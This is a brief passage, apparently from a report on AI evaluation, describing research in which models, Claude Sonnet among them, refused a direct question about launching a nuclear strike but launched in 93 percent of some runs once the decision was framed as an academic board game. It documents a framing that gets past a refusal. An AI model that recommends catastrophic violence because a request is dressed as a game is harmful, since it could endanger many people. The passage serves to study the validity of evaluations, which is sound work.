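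Touchent found direct evidence that the setting matters. When asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, Claude Sonnet in particular. Touchent then presented the decision as a move in an academic board game, and Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of the English-language runs in which the two sides were evenly matched. An agency that used only one of these tests would conclude that the model either never recommends nuclear strikes or nearly always does, depending on the test. A real request would resemble neither test. An official might ask for options to put before a minister by six o'clock and attach a file that contains the word "nuclear".
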